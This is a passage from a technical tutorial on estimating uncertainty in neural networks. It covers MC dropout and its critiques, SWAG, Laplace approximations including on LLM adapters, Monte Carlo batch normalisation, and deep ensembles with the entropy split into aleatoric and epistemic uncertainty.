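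The regression benchmarks are more systematic. They compare MC dropout with an earlier variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method, on ten datasets. MC dropout had the best NLL on all ten and the best or equal-best error on nine. Here are four of them, with lower values better throughout:

| Dataset | Examples | NLL, variational | NLL, prob. backprop. | NLL, MC dropout | Error, prob. backprop. | Error, MC dropout |
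|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 506 | 2.90 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 3.39 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.23 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 4.73 | 4.36 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 3.43 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

On the Boston data, the same network with a dropout rate of zero had an NLL of 2.59 and a root mean squared error of 3.07, so dropout accounted for a modest improvement. A more accurate mean and a well-chosen τ, which is the same for every input, also improve the NLL. These results therefore don't show that the spread is larger for inputs on which the network makes larger errors.

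The last experiment used the spread to guide exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent moved through a two-dimensional world, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. The usual strategy, epsilon-greedy, mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes acts at random. Gal and Ghahramani instead used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of action values and takes the best action under it. A single pass with dropout on provides such a draw. After an initial period of random moves, the Thompson sampling agent exceeded an average reward of 1 within 25 batches, while epsilon-greedy took 175. But the Thompson sampling agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still sampling random moves.

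### Whether the spread shrinks as data accumulate

That plateau illustrates a general objection that the reinforcement-learning researcher Ian Osband raised in 2016. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but a fixed dropout rate keeps injecting the same randomness. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave a short proof of this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Training minimises the average loss over the examples. Copying every example ten times leaves that average unchanged, so the best weights and the distribution of outputs stay the same. But a Bayesian who received ten times as many independent observations with the same values would become more certain.

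For example, suppose a network has only one unit, with a dropout rate of 0.1, and the correct output is always exactly 1. Each pass returns some value v with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the squared error is smallest when v = 1. The passes then have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million. If 100 identical units produce the output together, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03, but this is due to the network's width, not the amount of data.

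The proof assumes that the weight penalty stays fixed, whereas under Gal and Ghahramani's formula, weight decay falls to a tenth when there is ten times as much data. But weaker decay allows larger weights, which tend to increase the spread. A better reply is that training can partly compensate for the dropout rate. In the carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same spread by the end of training. Still, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept the main point in *Concrete Dropout*, which is that a network with a fixed rate can remove its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights to zero, and then it can't fit the data.

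Their solution is to learn the dropout rate of each layer along with the weights. For a layer with K units, this adds a term to the loss:

−(K/N) × H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards one half, while fitting the data generally favours a lower rate. In a layer of 1,024 units, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 adds about 377 to the total loss. With ten examples, that is 38 per example, enough to prevent the change, but with 10,000 it is only 0.04.

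Gradient descent can't directly adjust the dropout probability p when the mask is all-or-nothing. Concrete dropout therefore replaces the mask with a smooth function of p and a random number. The function's values are usually very close to 0 or 1, but they change gradually with p, so gradient descent can adjust p.

Gal and colleagues tested the method on noisy points from a straight line. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they ranged from 0.2 to 0.4, and the spread of predictions had fallen steadily. Rates also fell as a simulated agent gained experience balancing a pendulum on a cart, although the agent earned only as much reward as it did with a fixed rate of 0.1. On a road-scene labelling task, learned rates improved calibration and scored 67.4 for overlap with the correct labels, compared with 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate and 65.8 without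 dropout.

Learning the rates therefore overcomes the objection that the spread can't shrink, but it doesn't ensure that the spread shrinks at the right speed. Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee on its error relative to exact Bayesian inference. The rates were 0.2 to 0.4 after 10,000 examples of a straight line, which suggests that a large network's predictions may remain uncertain for a long time. The strongest reason to learn the rates is that it avoids training a large network repeatedly to find a good rate for each layer.

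### Gaps between clusters of data

Even with the best possible weights and rates, some patterns of uncertainty are out of reach for a shallow network. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove this for regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs. Let h_i(x) be the output of hidden unit i, and let w_i be its outgoing weight, which is random because of dropout. The masks are independent, so the variance of the network's output is

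Σ Var(w_i) × h_i(x)², plus a constant.

Each h_i is a straight line with its negative part replaced by zero, so its square is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or stays flat. A sum of convex functions is also convex, and between any two points a convex function never exceeds the higher of its values at those points. So if the spread is small at two clusters of data, it is also small everywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. Extrapolation experiments like the one on carbon dioxide can't reveal this limit, because a convex function can still grow outside the range of the data.

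To check that the problem lies in the approximation, Foong and colleagues compared MC dropout with two reference methods on data in two separate clusters. The reference methods were a slow but accurate sampling method and the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. Both gave much more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than near the data, while MC dropout gave no more uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters.

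The paper proves that the restriction disappears in principle with two hidden layers, because some such network with dropout can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. But training may not find that network, and similar failures persisted in experiments with deeper networks. Dropping inputs as well creates a different limit at any depth, because the variance then can't be small at both of two points whose mean predictions differ greatly. The results matter most for data with few input dimensions, such as measurements over time or across a map, where new points often fall between old ones.

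### Whether the method is Bayesian at all

A more basic criticism is that the random masks don't represent beliefs about the weights. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) note in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that a mask on P weights has only 2^P possible settings. The approximate posterior therefore consists of isolated points, each made by setting some weights in the same set to zero. It always has many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has one. The design of dropout determines where these peaks are, and the data influence them only through that single set of weights.

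A ten-weight regression model whose exact posterior is known illustrates this. Dropout gave 1,024 possible functions, none of them the true one, so it assigned the true model a probability of zero, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2. This test is harsh, since any finite collection of networks would fail it, including a useful ensemble. The more serious problem is that the spread of the functions may not reflect how well the data determine the weights.

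In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani found a related fault in the derivation. The KL divergence between an approximation made of isolated points and a continuous posterior is infinite, so the objective is ill-defined. The original derivation gives each point a tiny Gaussian width and treats the resulting large term as a constant. This recovers the dropout loss but weakens the claim that minimising it brings the approximation close to the posterior.

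Another interpretation keeps the probability theory but changes the model. *Bayesian Dropout* (Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt, 2015) derives dropout as rational inference under the constraint that the masks are not learned from the data. Ordinary Bayesian inference would give more weight to masks that explain the observations well. Under the constraint, inference instead uses the average logarithm of the probability over all masks, which heavily penalises weights that fit the data poorly under some of them. If two equally likely masks give an observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of only 0.3, so weights that give 0.5 under both masks would be preferable.

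Le Folgoc and colleagues similarly conclude that MC dropout amounts to changing the Bayesian model and leaving the masks at their prior. On either account, the spread measures how sensitive an answer is to missing units. That sensitivity may well correlate with error, but the derivation can't guarantee it, so a user has to check it on data.

### Recent results and networks trained without dropout

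*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) supports this caution. It compared MC dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, whose uncertainty rose both between and beyond the data. MC dropout reproduced neither rise. Its failure between the data agrees with Foong and colleagues' results. Its failure beyond the data goes further than the original experiments suggested, although they already showed that the outcome depends on the activation function.

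Gillis and Trappenberg conclude in their 2026 survey that MC dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, because its thinned networks are highly correlated and stay close to a single solution. They report that it generally does worse than deep ensembles under distribution shift, but still consider it a lightweight option when resources are limited.

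*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested uncertainty measures for deciding which images of diabetic eye disease to leave to a doctor. With MC dropout, the entropy of the averaged prediction scored 0.249, while mutual information, which isolates disagreement between passes, scored 0.425 (lower is better). The entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty, which evidently helped to identify errors. Anyone using MC dropout to select doubtful cases should therefore try the entropy of the averaged prediction before relying on disagreement alone.

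Many pretrained networks never used dropout, but it is easy to insert afterwards. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of brain-tumour segmentation, does this. It cites work by Ledda and others, who found dropout inserted after training competitive with dropout used during training, provided that the uncertainty measure is rescaled. Rescaling is necessary because the network has not adapted to missing units and the chosen dropout rate directly affects the spread of its predictions. For regression, one simple method is to divide each held-out error by its predicted standard deviation. If the root mean square of these ratios is 3, all the predicted standard deviations should be tripled.

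Rescaling leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. The variational derivation doesn't apply, because the network wasn't trained on the dropout loss. Inserted dropout can also reduce accuracy, so it may be better to keep the original prediction and use the dropout passes only to estimate uncertainty. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, instead attach uncertainty to the activations, with a method that leaves the network's predictions unchanged and needs only one pass. They report that it matches or outperforms strong alternatives for pretrained networks.

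For transformers, the best place to insert dropout is less clear. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) notes that most earlier work did not test attention and feed-forward layers separately, and varies dropout in both across 19 models.

### Choosing the passes, rate and placement

The sampling error of the mean is the standard deviation across passes divided by the square root of the number of passes. For the scan with a standard deviation of 0.26, that is 0.12 with 5 passes, 0.06 with 20 and 0.03 with 100. The estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 16% with 20 passes and 7% with 100, if the outputs are roughly normal. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth curves but found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses 20, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026)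 uses 100. A sensible starting point is 20 to 30 passes, with more if repeated runs lead to different decisions.

MC dropout requires no extra training if the network already uses dropout, and it stores only one set of weights. However, a prediction made with T passes takes T times the computation. Gal and Ghahramani observe that the passes can run in parallel and take no longer than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that small devices may not be able to run them in parallel. In *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation using Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2019), the running time barely changed up to five passes, the most the graphics processor could run in parallel, and then rose significantly. Additional passes had little effect on the quality of the estimates, so a robot with limited time lost little by using only a few.

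The dropout rate matters more than the number of passes. *Evidential Transformation Network* uses 0.2 for image classifiers and 0.1 for language models, whereas *probly* uses 0.5. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a grid search and found the highest accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%, with only a slight effect from weight decay. The most accurate rate may not give the best uncertainty estimates, so held-out NLL is a better criterion because it depends on both accuracy and uncertainty. If training several networks takes too much compute, concrete dropout can learn the rates in a single run.

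The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer. In practice, people often put it after each fully connected layer, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes. The spectra classifier has it after each batch normalisation. Dropout only before the last layer takes much less computation, because the earlier layers can be run once and their output stored, so that only the final step is repeated. Gillis and Trappenberg report that this clearly improves on a single softmax output but recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network. This method misses cases where the earlier layers have mapped an unfamiliar input to familiar features.

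When dropout is left on for prediction, only the dropout layers should be in training mode. Many libraries have one switch for training mode, which turns on dropout but also makes batch normalisation use the statistics of the current batch. The prediction for one input then depends on the other inputs in its batch, which adds variation unrelated to dropout.

Several variants of MC dropout change the masks. DropConnect removes individual weights instead of whole units, which gives finer-grained changes with about the same amount of computation. Masksembles uses a small, fixed set of overlapping masks, so its thinned networks behave more like members of an ensemble. Both require the same checks as ordinary MC dropout.

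### When to use it and how failure shows

MC dropout is a good choice when a network already has dropout, retraining would take too much compute and there is time for a few dozen passes. If there is enough compute for several training runs, a deep ensemble is usually better. If there is time for only one pass, the alternatives are the ordinary softmax confidence or a method designed for a single pass. A classifier that uses MC dropout may still need temperature scaling, which should be fitted to the averaged probabilities that the system will use.

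The main failures are easy to test for with labelled data.

- The spread adds no information. Compare its AUROC for detecting errors with that of the softmax confidence with dropout off. If the spread does no better, the extra passes are worthwhile only if averaging improves NLL or accuracy.
- The spread reflects the dropout rate more than the data. Train the network on a quarter of the data and then on all of it. If the spread on the same test inputs hardly changes while the error falls, it is not measuring epistemic uncertainty.
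- The network is overconfident in gaps. Remove a middle range of one input from the training data and check whether the spread rises there.
- The passes are too few. Repeat the whole procedure with new random masks and count how many inputs move across the threshold for human review.

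## Uncertainty from the optimiser's path, the loss curvature and batch statistics

Apart from dropout, ordinary training produces three kinds of information about how firmly the data determine the weights: the path of the weights late in training, the curvature of the loss where training stops, and the random variation in batch normalisation, all of which practitioners usually discard.

### The optimiser's path

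Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small random batch, so the weights keep moving as long as the learning rate stays high. They tend to move furthest in directions where the loss rises slowly, which is also where the data leave the weights most uncertain. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) uses this movement in a method called SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian).

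1. Take a trained network and continue training at a fairly high, constant learning rate.
2. At regular intervals, often once per epoch, update a running average of the weights and another of their squares. Also store the difference between the current weights and their running average, keeping only the last K differences.
3. Fit a Gaussian whose mean is the average weights and whose covariance is ½(Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K − 1)). Σ_diag contains each weight's variance, and the columns of D are the stored differences.
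4. Draw networks from the Gaussian, usually about 30, and average their predicted probabilities.

If a weight takes the values 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.3, its mean is 2.1 and its standard deviation is 0.23. The matrix D records how weights vary together. If two weights each vary but always sum to about 4, sampling them independently would produce sums that never occurred in training, and possibly a poor network. The covariance has a factor of ½ because both of its terms include the individual variances.

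Each sampled network needs its batch-normalisation statistics recomputed by running training data through it, because the stored mean and variance of each unit describe its values under earlier weights. If a unit's mean was 4 under those weights but is 6 under the sampled ones, subtracting 4 shifts the values passed to the next layer, and such errors accumulate with depth. Maddox and colleagues used a tenth of the training set to recompute the statistics on ImageNet. In a test on CIFAR-100, skipping the recomputation made NLL significantly worse.

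The width of SWAG's Gaussian has no firm theoretical basis. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with equal noise in every direction, the path has the right shape and the learning rate sets its size. Deep networks violate these assumptions, and the learning rate the theory recommends was at least ten times too large to use. The path also covers few directions in weight space, so SWAG probably underestimates the variance in most of the others. The learning rate is therefore a setting to tune on held-out NLL.

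For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues report an NLL of 0.660 for SWAG, compared with 0.692 for an average of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for five. SWAG lowered ECE from 0.101 to 0.059 on this network, but temperature scaling of the averaged weights reached 0.018. On a wider ResNet, SWAG had the lower ECE, at 0.011 compared with 0.022 for temperature scaling.

Snapshot ensembles use the path more directly. In *Snapshot Ensembles*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) repeatedly lower the learning rate until the network settles, save a copy, and raise the rate again to push the weights elsewhere. One training run produces several networks, and averaging their predictions gave an error rate of 17.4% on CIFAR-100. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that the early copies are inaccurate, and that the later, accurate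 ones are less diverse. Each copy adds to storage and prediction time.

### The curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation needs only the final weights and the shape of the loss around them. If the loss curves sharply, a small change in a weight makes the fit much worse, so the data determine that weight precisely. Let L be the loss summed over all training examples, plus the weight-decay penalty. Near its minimum w*, for a single weight,

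L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²,

where h is the curvature. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so it is approximately a Gaussian with mean w* and variance 1/h.

A two-class model with logit wx is trained on ten examples at x = 1, nine of them positive, with a penalty of 0.05w². The loss is lowest at w ≈ 2.0, where the predicted probability at x = 1 is 0.88. Each example adds 0.88 × 0.12 to the curvature and the penalty adds 0.1, for a total of 1.16. The variance is the inverse of this, about 0.87, so the weight is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.93. With 100 examples in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.33. The spread shrinks as data accumulate, which is not guaranteed with a fixed dropout rate.

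The penalty (λ/2)w² acts as a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, here 10, because it equals minus the logarithm of that density up to a constant. If a weight has no effect on the training predictions, the data add no curvature for it, so it keeps this prior variance. Most software averages the loss over examples instead of summing it, so λ is the decay rate times the number of examples. A rate of 0.0005 with 50,000 images gives λ = 25, or a prior standard deviation of 0.2.

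Because the weight is uncertain, so is the logit, which at input x has mean 2.0x and variance v = 0.87x². A standard approximation divides the mean logit by √(1 + πv/8) before converting it to a probability. At x = 1 this lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.85. At x = 10 the single fitted weight gives a confidence of almost exactly 1, while the approximation gives 0.97 and barely rises for larger x, because the logit's mean and standard deviation grow in proportion. Averaging the predicted probability exactly over the weight's distribution gives a confidence that approaches 0.98 as x grows, which is the probability that the weight is positive.

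### Last-layer and Kronecker-factored versions

With many weights, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of weights. A million weights would give a trillion entries. The Hessian of a trained network can also have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Practical versions replace the part of the Hessian that comes from the data with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from products of gradients and cannot have negative curvature.

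The Kronecker-factored version, KFAC, ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block by combining two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the block from a trillion entries to two million. A diagonal version takes less computation but ignores all interactions between weights.

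The last-layer version treats only the output weights as uncertain. A network with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 of these weights, few enough for a full matrix of 26 million entries. The earlier layers run once as usual.

Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem on confidence far from the training data covers this version for two-class ReLU networks. They tested it on pairs of similar classes, using random noise images scaled up a hundredfold. For a pair from CIFAR-10, average confidence on the noise was 98.9% for the ordinary network, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with a last-layer Laplace approximation. Confidence on real test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The researchers had chosen the prior variance partly by its effect on unscaled noise, which made the test easier.

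With more than two classes, the results were uneven. On MNIST, the last-layer version still had 99.9% confidence on noise scaled to extreme values, while KFAC on all layers had 55.6%. The last-layer version only slightly improved the separation of less extreme unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. On images of house numbers, it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9% but raised AUROC only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

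Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, compared many variants and recommend KFAC on the last layer of a trained network as the default. Applying the approximation to all layers after training often made the network underfit, and diagonal versions did significantly worse than KFAC. The prior variance can be tuned on the training data alone by maximising the estimated marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. For a network with d uncertain weights and covariance Σ, the estimate is

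exp(−L(w*)) × (2π)^(d/2) × √det Σ,

where L includes the full logarithm of the prior, with its normalising constant. Without that constant, a wider prior would always look better.

In their experiments, the default Laplace method added almost no training or prediction time. SWAG nearly doubled training time and, with 30 samples, took more than ten times as long to predict. For detecting unfamiliar images with a CIFAR-10 network, AUROC was 92.1% for ordinary confidence, 92.2% for Laplace, 91.3% for SWAG and 94.0% for separately trained networks. Laplace made the confidence values less extreme but barely improved how well they separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Daxberger and colleagues' *laplace* library works with PyTorch, and *laplax* (2025) works with JAX.

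### Randomness in batch normalisation

After training, batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages instead of each batch's own statistics, which removes the randomness of the batches. Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, bring the randomness back at prediction time, a method called Monte Carlo batch normalisation:

1. Draw a random batch from the training set, of the same size as in training.
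2. Compute the mean and variance of every normalised unit on that batch.
3. Run the new input through the network using those statistics.
4. Repeat with new batches, then take the mean and spread of the outputs.

The batch size controls how much randomness this adds. If a unit's values have standard deviation s and the examples are independent, the mean of a batch of M examples varies with standard deviation s/√M. That is 0.18s for a batch of 32 and 0.04s for a batch of 512. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so more data need not reduce the spread, which is also the objection to fixed-rate dropout. The Bayesian derivation under weight decay also assumes uncorrelated units and no learned gains or shifts, and real networks violate these assumptions.

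For a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo batch normalisation reduced NLL from 0.32 to 0.28. A single random pass gave 0.36, worse than the ordinary network, and there was little improvement beyond eight passes. On eight regression datasets, Teye and colleagues scored each method from 0, for a constant variance, to 100, for the best possible variance for each test case. Few scores exceeded 10 for either this method or MC dropout. Monte Carlo batch normalisation beat MC dropout on six of the eight datasets on one measure and four on another, so neither was clearly better.

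Performance deteriorated with batches smaller than 16, which is a problem for large images because fewer fit in memory. Storing the batch statistics instead of the batches saves memory and avoids keeping training data in the finished product. Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Batch Normalization*, propose a related approximation to reduce memory and computation. These methods don't help with most transformers, because they use layer normalisation, which introduces no randomness from the batch.

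### Adapters on large language models

A covariance over billions of weights is impractical, but fine-tuning often changes far fewer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where A and B are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applied KFAC Laplace to the roughly six million adapter weights of Llama2-7B. On a small commonsense-reasoning dataset, ECE fell from 31.2% to 2.1%, but only to 22.8% when just the output layer's adapter was treated as uncertain. Laplace needed no held-out data in that test. With a fifth of the training data set aside, temperature scaling came close, with an NLL of 0.68 compared with 0.66 for Laplace and 2.75 for the uncorrected model.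 Calibration remained poor under distribution shift. For a model fine-tuned on general multiple-choice questions, Laplace reduced ECE on law questions only from 35.2% to 24.7%.

A more recent benchmark, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It tested adapters on the Qwen3 language and vision-language models. Laplace performed inconsistently across datasets, and temperature scaling was often as good as more complex methods. The Bayesian methods helped most with little training data, and their advantage disappeared as the training set grew. But when the models chose which examples to label next, starting from only ten, Laplace did worse than the other Bayesian methods, possibly because so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature.

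The two studies also report different memory demands because they measured different stages. Yang and colleagues report an overhead of 1–5% for fine-tuning and collecting the curvature. Samplawski and colleagues found very high demands, growing with model size, during prediction, when the method needs the derivatives of the outputs with respect to every adapter weight. Anyone considering Laplace for a large model should measure memory during prediction.

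*Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to adapters, and *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) applies SWAG to them. Storing 22 copies of a six-million-weight adapter takes about 2% as many numbers as storing a seven-billion-weight model. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter without using the curvature, and searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance.

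### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Works on a finished network? | What to store | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | After some further training | K + 2 copies of the weights | About 30 |
| Snapshot ensemble | No, it needs its own training schedule | One copy of the weights per snapshot | One per snapshot |
| Last-layer Laplace | Yes, with access to training data | Curvature of the output layer | One |
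| KFAC Laplace, all layers | Yes, with access to training data | Two matrices per layer | One with derivatives, or many samples |
| Monte Carlo batch normalisation | Yes, if it has batch normalisation | Training batches or their statistics | About 8 to 50 |

Last-layer Laplace is the best method to try first on a trained classifier, since it is quick to fit and needs no held-out data. SWAG makes sense when the model can be trained further and slow predictions are acceptable. Monte Carlo batch normalisation suits older convolutional networks without dropout. If labelled held-out data are available and future inputs will resemble them, temperature scaling is simpler than all three and often as well calibrated.

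If SWAG's sampled networks are individually much less accurate than the network with average weights, the Gaussian is too wide, and if they all give the same answers, it is too narrow. A Laplace approximation with too large a prior variance is underconfident on held-out data. With batch normalisation, if the results change considerably with the batch size, the spread depends more on the batch size than on the data.

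### The neighbourhood of one solution

The loss of a neural network has many separate low regions, and training ends in one of them. Laplace and SWAG fit a Gaussian around that region, while Monte Carlo batch normalisation keeps the learned weights fixed and varies only the batch statistics. Suppose one solution recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. Both may classify the training photographs correctly but disagree about a cow on a beach. Small changes to the first solution won't reveal that disagreement. Snapshot ensembles raise the learning rate to reach other regions, but Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the saved copies typically stay in the same one. Last-layer Laplace is even more restricted because it treats the learned features as certain.

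Daxberger and colleagues argue that a single region may be less limiting than it seems, since even nearby weights can produce quite different functions. SWAG's NLL on CIFAR-100 was close to that of five separately trained networks, which supports this argument for familiar inputs. But averaging three independent SWAG runs improved that NLL further, from 0.660 to 0.618, so one region did not contain everything useful. A direct check is to train a second network from a different random start. If the two networks disagree on new inputs much more than the samples around either one disagree with each other, the local spread is too small.

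## Training several networks and measuring their disagreement

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and the differences between members show how far an answer depends on the particular solution that training reached. Engineers had long averaged networks to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned the practice into a method for estimating uncertainty:

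1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy for classification.
2. Start M networks from different random weights. The default is M = 5.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order. The runs don't interact, so they can take place in parallel.
4. Average the predicted probabilities.

In older ensembles, each member often trains on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. A resample of N examples misses each example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37, so a member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. They also tried training on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss, which helped on some datasets but is optional.

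Averaging helps because the members' errors partly cancel. Suppose the true outcome is 1 and two networks give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The averaged prediction, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. This is 0.04 lower, which equals the variance of the two predictions. An ensemble's Brier score can therefore never be worse than the average of its members' scores, though it can be worse than the best member's. The same holds for NLL.

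The first few networks bring most of the benefit, as these ImageNet results from the original paper show:

| Networks | Error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks achieve 88% of the improvement in NLL that ten achieve.

### Why separate starts find different solutions

Gradient descent lowers the loss from whatever weights a network starts with, so networks with different starting weights can end in different low-loss regions. The two cow classifiers are an example, since they agreed on the training photographs but disagreed on the beach photographs.

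Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how far five networks diverged from their average on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The divergence was 0.384 for networks trained from separate starts and 0.153 for networks saved at different points in one training run. For networks whose weights were drawn from a Gaussian around one solution, it was 0.087 if the Gaussian included correlations between weights and 0.034 if it did not.

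Making networks less accurate can easily make their predictions diverge, so Fort and colleagues also plotted disagreement against accuracy. At similar accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than those from any of four sampling methods, including dropout, and the gap widened with harder datasets and stronger networks. The random starting weights contributed more to the disagreement than the random order of the data. A curved path of low loss can connect two of the trained networks, but the predictions change along it.

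Starting each network from different random weights doesn't protect against errors that all the networks share. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Splitting uncertainty into disagreement and shared doubt

The entropy of a prediction p over K classes is H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, in bits. It is zero for a certain prediction and log₂ K for a uniform one. Let p_m be member m's prediction and p̄ the average of all M. Then

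H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which they usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from p̄, so it is zero only when all members predict the same distribution.

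If two ensembles both give an average probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, both have a total entropy of 1 bit.

- If every member gives 0.5, every member's entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.
- If half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.01, each member's entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

For regression, each member predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². With μ̄ as the average of the means, the ensemble's variance is

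(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)².

Suppose three networks estimate a distance as 10, 12 and 14 metres, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2 metres. The average variance is 2 and the variance of the means is 2.67, so the total variance is 4.67, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres.

Leaving out the predicted variances is a common but risky shortcut, as *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks*, a 2026 study of molecules, illustrates.

 

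That study trained ensembles of five networks on squared error alone, so their intervals depended only on disagreement. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained only 34% to 84% of them. When the networks also predicted variances, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues obtained a better negative log-likelihood than MC dropout on a standard energy dataset (1.38 compared with 1.99), but a higher root mean squared error (2.09 compared with 1.66).

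### Does the split isolate two kinds of uncertainty?

The entropy split is mathematically correct, but whether its two terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that knows nothing about a two-class problem and so treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. All its uncertainty should be epistemic, yet the split assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric term and only 0.28 to the epistemic term, which is the mutual information. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1 and considers both equally likely, even though such a learner already knows a lot. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

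They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, the aleatoric term must be zero, however noisy the labels are.

Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-network ensembles on growing shares of CIFAR-10. The members' average entropy, which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, started high and fell as the training set grew, although more training data can't make the test images less ambiguous. On shapes from a class absent from training, the ensemble gave higher estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while a Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic estimate.

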